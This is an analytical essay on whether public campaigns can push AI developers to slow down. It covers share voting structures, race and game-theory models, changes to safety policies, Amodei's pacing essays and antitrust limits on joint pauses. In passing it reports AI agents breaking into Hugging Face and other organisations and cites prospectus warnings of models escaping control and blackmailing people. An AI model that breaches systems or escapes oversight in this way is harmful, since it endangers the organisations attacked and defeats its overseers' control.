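OpenAI says its run rate grew by more than 70% in the third quarter, which began with the attack on Hugging Face. Growth stopped in October and November, which people familiar with the business blamed on the poor reception of a new model, GPT-6.2. Investors who hesitated over the funding round pointed to OpenAI's losses, which are far larger than Anthropic's, at a time when markets also doubted that spending on AI would pay off. The incidents may have added to these financial concerns, since the pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra disrupted OpenAI's releases that autumn, but nobody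 has shown how much.

Sam Altman said OpenAI had delayed its listing to address safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). If that was the main reason, the delay is the largest financial consequence of the incidents so far. The reason was also convenient, because OpenAI would have been selling shares in a falling market, with bigger losses and lower revenue than a competitor that had just listed.

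Anthropic's share sale suggests that investors are indifferent to this kind of pressure. Before the sale, the company had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. It was also facing a lawsuit in which advocacy groups allege that it and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Investors still asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Some institutions had pushed for a lower valuation than the $2 trillion under discussion in October. Their reported reasons included choppy markets, too much exposure to AI and public opposition to data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *‘Dean Of Valuation’ Aswath Damodaran Trims His Anthropic IPO View*.

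Future incidents could move Anthropic's share price, but the effect may be hard to see. The shares fell 36% from their first-day high to their low six days later, then rose 65% in just over a week. A permanent 5% loss of sales, amounting to 0.4% of the valuation, would be undetectable among swings of that size. Even a 5% fall in the share price after a scandal would be hard to tell from an ordinary bad day without comparing Anthropic with other AI shares.

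### Who can outvote whom

Anthropic has five kinds of shares, and the public can buy only one of them.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and early investors | One vote a share on general matters, 49.9% of the total |
| F (a single share) | A company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
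| E | Employees other than those co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires it |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the other three directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that the co-founders decide by majority how to cast their single share, so four people can defeat all other shareholders combined. Damodaran called the arrangement "designed in hell for shareholders", according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*.

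The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of independent trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Its job is to keep the company to its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but the directors it elects form a majority of the board and could. However, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the co-founders and employees together overrule the trust, so it would probably fail to impose a pause if they united to oppose one.

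This protects the founders from impatient investors as well as from campaigners. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," Dario Amodei said on the day of the listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Shareholders cannot replace him, whether they oppose a delay or want one. The share price may still influence him. Each of the seven co-founders owns roughly 240 million Class A shares, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so each holding was worth about $29 billion at the December record.

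The founders of Google and Meta keep control through shares with extra votes. Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin own enough of them to cast just over half of all votes. Mark Zuckerberg casts about 61% of the votes at Meta while owning around an eighth of the company. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. In the restructuring of October 2025 it received about 26% of the shares in the company that runs the business, while Microsoft held about 27%. Later funding rounds have presumably reduced both stakes. The foundation's control does not depend on its stake, because it alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can also halt the release of a model. But when the restructuring took effect, almost the same people sat on both boards, so it is hard to imagine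 one overruling the other.

### What shareholder proposals have achieved

In the United States, shareholders can ask a company to put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. The result is almost always advisory, so managers can ignore a majority, though most are reluctant to. AI proposals have usually asked for a report, which is one of the easiest demands for a company to meet.

Shareholder proposals on AI have lost, though some drew substantial support. In February 2024 the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, asked Apple to disclose how it used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed, and 37.5% of votes backed the request. A few months later the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Meta and Alphabet to report on the risk of their AI spreading misinformation. Its proposals won 16.7% of votes at Meta and 17.6% at Alphabet.

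Meta's proposal lost by a wide margin, but if Zuckerberg cast his 61% of the votes against it, at least 43% of the remaining votes supported it. Apple has no controlling shareholder, so similar discontent there produced a vote too large for managers to dismiss as fringe. The comparison suggests that outside shareholders care about AI risks to some degree and that founders' votes hide their concern.

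A large minority vote can still embarrass a board and give campaigners a number to publicise, but campaigners at Anthropic will have to wait for such a vote. Under the federal rule as it stood in 2025, a shareholder had to hold $25,000 of stock for a year, or a smaller amount for longer, before filing a proposal. Someone who bought Anthropic stock on the first day of trading could not file before November 2027.

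### The five days when OpenAI's board acted alone

The one time a developer's board removed its chief executive, votes did not settle the outcome. In November 2023 a six-member nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and the investors who had funded its growth, led by Microsoft, had no say in choosing the board. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft learned of this only minutes before the public did.

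Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The board refused and on Sunday night appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Microsoft's Satya Nadella then announced that he would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest, to run a new research group. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, although he had voted to remove Altman. By late Tuesday Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

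The board had every vote it needed, but Microsoft had the computing power, a licence to OpenAI's technology and an open offer of jobs. The directors could keep control of OpenAI, but nearly all its staff might leave by the end of the week. Employees also stood to lose money, because they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Loyalty to Altman and distrust of a board that explained itself badly probably mattered too, but the letter doesn't show how much each one did.

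A law firm's review for the new board, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. So the episode was not a case of profit winning out over safety. If the directors had been able to point to a dangerous model, some staff might have sided with them.

Still, the events show that winning over a board, or a trust that elects one, is not enough to change a company's course. Anthropic's rules give its employees and founders a legal way to resist through their votes, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign. Anthropic's employees also have a reason to protect the share price for now. Non-founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, but most must keep the rest for up to 180 days, a period that ends in May 2027.

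### What a listing exposes

Selling shares to the public gives outsiders new ways to put pressure on a company. A listed company must publish audited accounts and report important events, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic's prospectus already warns of cyberattacks and of blackmail by AI models that escape its control. If a disaster follows, those warnings will help its legal defense, because the company told buyers what might happen. Promises carry more legal risk than warnings. When Amodei said on listing day that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its models are safe, he was speaking to shareholders as well as the public. American courts often excuse such vague assurances, so a suit would have a better chance if the company had said it would run a specific test and then did not.

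Insurance may cover little of the damage. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of its sources thought the amount was much smaller. The next month the paper reported that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion for using pirated copies of their books. That is five times OpenAI's reported cover, but only about a thousandth of Anthropic's present valuation.

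Catastrophic losses would be different because shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so damage beyond the company's value costs them nothing extra. The legal economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986 and argued that it leaves firms with too little reason to be careful. Even a perfectly rational investor will therefore give less weight to the worst accidents than the victims would.

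Anthropic's shareholders have one more tool because it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware law lets shareholders sue over whether directors have done this, but only shareholders who own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million of its shares. At the December record price, $2 million buys about 16,400 shares, which the plaintiffs could sell after the suit. Open Philanthropy spent more than $2 million on the cage-free campaigns. The suit would be hard to win, because directors meet this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary sound judgement could have approved it.

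## Ask what leaders think happens if they slow down

The people who run the leading AI developers have a good deal of freedom to put safety ahead of profit. Mark Zuckerberg can outvote everyone else at Meta, and Anthropic's shareholders cannot remove Dario Amodei. Several of these leaders say they would like the industry to move more slowly, but that a company slowing down alone would lose ground to its rivals without making anyone much safer. An executive who believes this sees little reason to give in to a campaign that asks one company to slow down.

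### Contests with one prize

In most industries, a company can come second and still make a lot of money. Kroger makes billions of dollars a year although Walmart sells far more food. In a winner-take-all contest, such as two drug companies racing for the same patent, nearly the whole reward goes to whoever finishes first.

The difference changes what a delay costs. Suppose two developers are competing for $100 billion of future profit, and slowing down would cut one company's chance of finishing first from 50% to 25%. If the winner gets $55 billion and the loser $45 billion, slowing down costs that company $2.5 billion on average. If the winner gets everything, it costs $25 billion.

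AI executives worry about the second kind of contest because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The first developer to achieve this might advance too quickly for others to catch up.

### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such a contest affects caution. In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

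A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Its payoff is 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The result depends on what the teams know. Suppose none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. It also makes its AI riskier in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one time in n, so it loses ε/n. The teams stop cutting when gain and loss are equal:

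s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

Safety, s, can be at most 1. With two fully hostile teams and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x ÷ (en − e + 1), so weak teams cut the most corners. If everyone knows everything, the strongest team wins and needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up. Its safety is Δ ÷ e, where Δ is the gap between the two. Putting numbers into Armstrong and colleagues' formulas gives these chances of disaster:

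| Teams | Hostility (e) | Weight of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. In that case, a larger field makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win. Lower hostility always reduces the danger. In the last row, skill matters four times as much as in the row above, so a team gains less by skimping on precautions and the risk falls sharply.

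Oddly, teams in the model are safest when none of them knows who is ahead, because no team knows that it has a close rival or has fallen behind. Campaigners usually want developers to disclose more, and public rankings already show roughly where each company's released models stand. This result suggests that campaigners should press developers to disclose safety practices before research progress. Anthropic made a similar distinction when it redacted much of METR's evidence on the company's research speed.

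Having few developers also looks better here than it did earlier. It is hard to start a cascade with only five targets, but a race among five is less dangerous than one among fifteen.

The model has one race and one winner, while real developers release several AI models a year and can respond to one another. Its teams cannot negotiate, though Armstrong and colleagues recommend that real ones build trust, share technology or merge. The model also assumes, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, that a disaster hurts every firm equally, including the one that caused it. But reputational damage falls mostly on the company responsible, so a campaign might change the answer.

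### Two companies and a slowdown

A smaller game shows how much damage that would take. Suppose companies A and B are each worth about $1 trillion, and each must decide whether to slow down for a few months or keep racing. The invented figures below are A's gain or loss in billions of dollars, compared with both companies racing. B's are the mirror image.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | +10 | −40 |
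| A races | +30 | 0 |

If both companies slow, each gains a little because accidents become less likely and neither loses its place. But whatever B does, A does better by racing. A gains $30 billion instead of $10 billion if B slows, and breaks even instead of losing $40 billion if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and each ends up $10 billion worse off than if both had slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) describes the developers' position that way.

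Now add a campaign that makes racing cost A some reputation, which means subtracting the expected damage from both figures in the bottom row.

| Expected damage from racing | If B slows | If B races | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn | Racing pays 25, slowing pays 10 | Racing pays −5, slowing pays −40 | Races either way |
| $30bn | Racing pays 0, slowing pays 10 | Racing pays −30, slowing pays −40 | Copies B |
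| $50bn | Racing pays −20, slowing pays 10 | Racing pays −50, slowing pays −40 | Slows either way |

The campaign doesn't change A's decision if the expected damage is below $20 billion. The earlier estimate for a developer of this size was $1–5 billion, assuming the campaign had a 10% chance of success. Even if a successful campaign would cost A the full $50 billion, A would follow B only if it thought the campaign had at least a 40% chance of success.

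When the damage is between $20 billion and $40 billion, A will slow or race depending on which B does. The campaign has not made A willing to slow first, but it has made a joint slowdown stable once it begins. In practice, the damage would probably be larger for a company that raced after its rival had slowed, because it would stand out, as Kroger and Walmart did when they missed their egg deadlines.

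Some leaders may be in what game theorists call an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose racing while B slows is worth only $5 billion to A's executives instead of $30 billion, because they fear an accident or doubt that a lead over a paused rival would last. Then A would rather slow down if B does, even without a campaign. But A can't be sure that B will, and wrongly trusting B would cost it $40 billion.

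If p is the probability that B slows, A should slow when

10p − 40(1 − p) ≥ 5p

which works out at p ≥ 0.89. A needs to be nearly nine-tenths sure. Damage of $5 billion from racing would lower that to 78%, so a campaign far too weak to matter in the prisoner's dilemma makes some difference here.

Early warning of cheating helps more. If A could find out within weeks that B was cheating and resume work, misplaced trust would cost $5 billion instead of $40 billion, and A would need to be only 50% sure that B would comply. Outside evaluators at both companies could supply that warning if they had access to training and could report what they saw.

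A campaigner therefore has to work out which game a leader thinks he is playing. Speeches don't reliably show this, because a leader in either game has reason to say he would slow down if his rivals did.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI wrote into their policies

Written policies are harder to disown than speeches. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that until February 2026 Anthropic described its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company dropped that language in version 3.0.

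Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It calls this a "collective action problem". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

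Rivals were only part of the explanation Anthropic (2026) gave in its announcement. It also wrote that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Some of the safeguards it had promised for later models were probably beyond any single company, and it cited the research organisation RAND, which had described the strongest grade of protection against model theft as "currently not possible". A company that finds a promise too hard to keep can prefer to talk about its competitors, but Anthropic gave both reasons.

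The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, AI policy researchers at GovAI, point to a footnote that served as an escape clause. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency". A later version let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

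Even so, Williams and Freund argue that the pledge made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. In the game's terms, the pledge raised the damage Anthropic would suffer from racing, and withdrawing it lowered that damage again. They still prefer an honest policy to a promise nobody would keep, and though they disliked the new version at first, they came round to it. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own promises and cite Anthropic's example.

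Version 3.0 replaced the pledge with commitments that depend on what rivals do. Its promises to delay apply only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
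| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close race with at least one careless rival | No promise to delay |

The last row, which follows from Anthropic's list but is not on it, describes the situation most people in the industry fear. The pattern is close to Armstrong and colleagues' result for teams that know one another's strength, where the leader becomes less cautious as its lead shrinks, and is not cautious at all in a tie. Anthropic may still choose to pause in a close race. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, and the July 2026 version of the policy kept the appendix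 on competitors.

OpenAI had addressed the same worry earlier, in April 2025, by adding a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks really had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

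Those conditions make the clause narrower than its critics feared, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause may not survive, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the whole framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

A campaign that damages one careless developer could therefore influence its rivals too. If xAI or Meta released a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI could cite it to loosen its rules, and Anthropic could say that the condition for matching its rivals no longer held. Anthropic has expressed a similar fear about commercial competition, warning investors that it could lose customers to cheaper models.

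### Amodei's essay and the replies

By the summer of 2026, the leaders' public position had shifted toward slowing down. Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt, and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking for an international way to slow it. On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models.

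He gave two reasons. AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer. He had also studied OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He asked every developer to act as if the incident had been its own.

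Amodei rejected the 2023 call for a six-month pause at the time and still does, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He wrote that an extra year or two would be useful now because current models are good subjects for study. He defines pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, not as halting training.

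He said Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. Limits on the rate of progress would need agreement among companies in democratic countries, with government help where the law was an obstacle, and a wider agreement would also have to include authoritarian governments. He committed unconditionally to the step that gave up little and made the steps that gave up more depend on others, as the two-company game would predict.

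Altman agreed about pacing and made the same offer on evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk replied that Amodei was right and that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Holding back a finished model is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping training, but it does nothing about accidents inside the company, where the Hugging Face attack began. Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters.

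Zuckerberg disagreed. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. That delay is evidence against the idea that no company can slow down alone. But delaying a release is a mild form of slowing down, and Meta may have done it to avoid an embarrassing launch.

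A company's position in the race may explain some of the disagreement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. If everyone slows by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company in third or fourth place gains less, because the same agreement would hold it there. In the two-company table, the +10 for a joint slowdown might be +20 for the leader and 0 for the follower.

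Amodei may sincerely want a slowdown that would also suit his company. But campaigners who ask every developer for the same delay should expect the strongest resistance from the ones trying to catch up.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It also describes stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

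### Whether falling behind is fatal

The leaders' argument depends on a lost lead being hard to recover, but the industry's history so far suggests that it isn't. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By one count, the top rank on the index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks.

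That record is less reassuring than it looks. Models can swap places over differences too small for customers to notice, and the changes may all be among the same few companies. The index also leaves out systems that developers use only internally, because Epoch can't test them.

Revenue gives the same impression. Anthropic and OpenAI both grew fast in the third quarter of 2026, even though OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. In a winner-take-all market, one company's gain would mostly be the other's loss, but here the whole market was growing, which can hide the damage from losing share. OpenAI's growth then stalled after a poorly received model, so weak products do hurt revenue. But Anthropic had trailed OpenAI among business customers before overtaking it.

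Amodei also offers evidence against his own position. In the November essay, published when Anthropic was worth over $1 trillion, he wrote that the company had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to follow its mission. He added that a careful company still influences its rivals when it is not in first place, though less strongly. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take an interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but doubts that Anthropic's standards are high enough to justify racing to spread them. He also thinks the company has sometimes acted well to its own disadvantage, sometimes hasn't, and sometimes had little choice.

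The best argument for the leaders' fear is that a small lead could grow over the next few years if AI does more of the research. Claude now writes more than 80% of Anthropic's code, according to Axios, and METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have passed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

The effect of a pause depends on whether having better models speeds up a developer's research. Suppose all developers improve at the same speed and one of them stops for two months. It falls two months behind and stays two months behind as long as everyone keeps moving at the same speed, however fast that is. Now suppose the leader's better models let it do research one and a half times as fast as its rival. In six months it does work that would take its rival nine months, so its lead grows from two months to five, and the larger lead speeds up its research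 further.

Rapid progress alone doesn't justify the belief in a winner-take-all contest. The leader's AI must also speed up the leader's research more than a rival's AI speeds up the rival's. The rival also has capable models and can often buy the leader's, so the advantage must come mostly from systems the leader keeps to itself, which are the part of the industry outsiders know least about. Alberto thinks it will be hard for anyone else to catch Anthropic and OpenAI. That would fit a growing gap between those two and the rest, though greater resources could produce the same gap.

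Fear of catastrophe alone does not determine whether a company slows down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a disaster hurts every competitor, and finds that companies may race however large the disaster would be. In a simple version of the reasoning, a company expects its rival to go ahead anyway. If joining the race would not change the probability of disaster, the company's expected loss is the same whether or not it races, so its decision depends only on the prize.

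The cancellation fails if the company's own caution lowers the risk. In the earlier example of five developers, each with a 10% chance of a serious accident, one developer's caution cut the total risk from 41% to 35%. If the loss is valued at $1 trillion, that reduction is worth about $60 billion, more than the whole cost of slowing alone in the two-company table. Much of that benefit would go to the public, so a company that counted only its own losses would value it at less.

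Executives have more reason to slow down if they think their own lab could cause an accident than if they think the danger comes from careless rivals. The 2026 break-ins showed OpenAI and Anthropic that their own labs could cause one, in a way that no outside argument had. Altman told reporters that the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

### A promise to stop if the others stop

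Protesters have tried to use the leaders' usual argument that they cannot slow down alone. Stop the AI Race, a campaign that held marches in 2026, asked chief executives to promise publicly that they would pause if the other leading developers did the same. The promise would not require any of them to act alone.

Anthropic has come close to agreeing to a conditional pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a June essay in which the company's institute wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were systems to verify compliance and other developers near the frontier did the same. This is weaker than a promise, and the condition is demanding. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same terms and be able to check on one another.

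Amodei's November statement that a pause is undesirable fits poorly with that. Mowshowitz reads Amodei's objection about authoritarian states as applying to a pause by America or Anthropic alone, so it would not rule out a joint one. But Amodei also objected that AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely, and those reasons would apply even if everyone paused. Mowshowitz repeats the writer Scott Alexander's request that Amodei say plainly whether he would want a pause that included all relevant parties.

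Campaigners can use the answer to tell whether an executive is in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, he loses almost nothing by promising to stop if the others do, since he wants to do that anyway. In a prisoner's dilemma, he hopes to keep racing while his rivals stop, so he will refuse, or agree in terms so loose that he can escape them. If he refuses, he also loses his best excuse, that his rivals won't stop. Altman endorsed pacing and evaluators in his September reply to Amodei, but campaigners can't tell from that what OpenAI would do if everyone else stopped training.

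A company that promises to pause only if its rival verifiably does so never ends up for long in the −40 box, the game's worst outcome. But two such promises can leave both companies racing for ever, because if A will stop only once B has stopped, and B only once A has, both can carry on without breaking their promises.

One solution is for each company to promise to stop on a fixed date if every developer on a named list has signed the same promise by then. Treaties often work this way, taking effect once enough countries have ratified them. The developers would still need to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides, all of which Anthropic says a credible pause must specify.

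A longer list also requires more confidence in each rival. In the assurance game, A had to be 89% sure that its one rival would stop. With four rivals, all of whom must stop, A would have to be about 97% sure of each. A list of only OpenAI and Anthropic would be much easier to complete, but it would leave both exposed if xAI, Google or a Chinese developer caught up during the pause. A list including everyone would protect them better but might never be complete, in which case the signatories would carry on as before.

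American competition law makes it harder for companies to pause together. Felstead explains that agreements between competitors to limit output are normally illegal whatever their justification, and that a joint pause looks like one. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers use public safety to justify its ban on competitive bidding. A company that decides on its own to pause, even under public pressure, runs little antitrust risk because it has made no agreement. The risk of a joint pause grows with each feature that would make it work, such as firm commitments, notice to the other companies and penalties for cheating.

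Felstead describes a version that would be easier to defend, in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, which tests models and triggers the pauses. Even then, one company's failed test would stop another company's work, and a court might treat the separate contracts as a single agreement among the developers. A company that lost in court could owe three times the damage it had caused. Congress could remove most of the problem by requiring developers to stop at set danger thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

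The marchers' legally safest demand is therefore also their loosest. A chief executive can announce on his own what his company would do if others stopped, and his lawyers will probably object less than they would to a signed pact. If several do so, campaigners will at least know which of them meant it when they blamed their rivals. A government would then probably have to supply the list of names, the date and the referee.

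## Prepare for the national-security reply

The government that might one day oversee a joint pause already has strong views on how fast American developers should go. Many officials and executives describe the leading developers as national assets in a contest with China. A national champion is a company that its government treats as important to the country's power and helps against foreign competitors. The companies that bought eggs were not national champions, so cage-free campaigners never had to answer a national-security argument.

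### What the status does for a target

Under the decision rule, national-champion status makes a company less likely to concede. Critics appear to be helping a foreign rival, so fewer people join the campaign. Government contracts replace some of the revenue lost when customers leave. Officials who depend on the company have a reason to oppose the laws campaigners want, and they can punish the company for conceding.

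Let C be the ordinary cost of conceding, P the loss from official punishment and q the chance of that punishment. Let D be the loss from a successful campaign and p the chance that it succeeds. The company concedes when

C + qP < pD

The table below sets D at $10 billion, the low end of the earlier range for a developer worth $1 trillion. The probabilities and the cost of punishment are invented.

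| Demand | What officials do | C | qP | pD | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit outside testers | Nothing | $20m | $0 | 10% × $10bn = $1bn | Agrees |
| Admit outside testers | Say the campaign helps China, halving its chances | $20m | $0 | 5% × $10bn = $0.5bn | Agrees |
| Refuse some military work | Nothing | $200m | $0 | $1bn | Agrees |
| Refuse some military work | Threaten to blacklist the company | $200m | 20% × $5bn = $1bn | $1bn | Refuses |

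Talk of China gives a company little reason to refuse a demand it can easily meet, though it could decide a close case such as a two-week release delay. The threat of government punishment is a stronger reason, and officials can threaten to punish one kind of concession while leaving others alone.

### Official plans, lobbying and elections

*Winning the Race*, the White House's 2025 AI policy plan, called achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. OpenAI had made a similar case to the White House that March, citing DeepSeek as evidence that America's lead was narrowing and asking for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. That summer the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

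OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta spent about $26 million, much of it on subjects other than AI. Far more money went into the 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend without limit but cannot give money to candidates. People in the AI industry funded both of the main AI super PAC networks, which disagreed about regulation. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

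| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers include | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54m | More than $63m |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8m against him | $15m for him |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future won more often largely because it backed candidates in safe seats. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an Intercept analysis which found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Its biggest gamble failed when Darline Graham, a Republican senator, lost in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points. Committees in or close to its network had spent $4.8 million backing her, according to UA.News' *AI-linked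 committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost his primary in June although his backer, Public First, outspent Leading the Future, which opposed him, by almost two to one. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman, who had already given Leading the Future $25 million, withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million. QuitGPT's boycott had no comparable effect on his political giving, which suggests that OpenAI's leaders listen more closely to their staff than to outsiders.

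The message about China seems to have persuaded few voters. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said in Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026) that "Beat China" did "not resonate at all" where Republicans needed it to. Voters were angrier about data centres. By August, candidates of both parties had spent more than $35 million on advertisements against data centres, according to *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026). Republicans lost seats for many reasons, though, and the industry does not need to win elections to prevent regulation. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop one.

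### Anthropic's two refusals

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other American developers. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. According to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic asked for two exceptions, arguing that current models were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans violated their fundamental rights.

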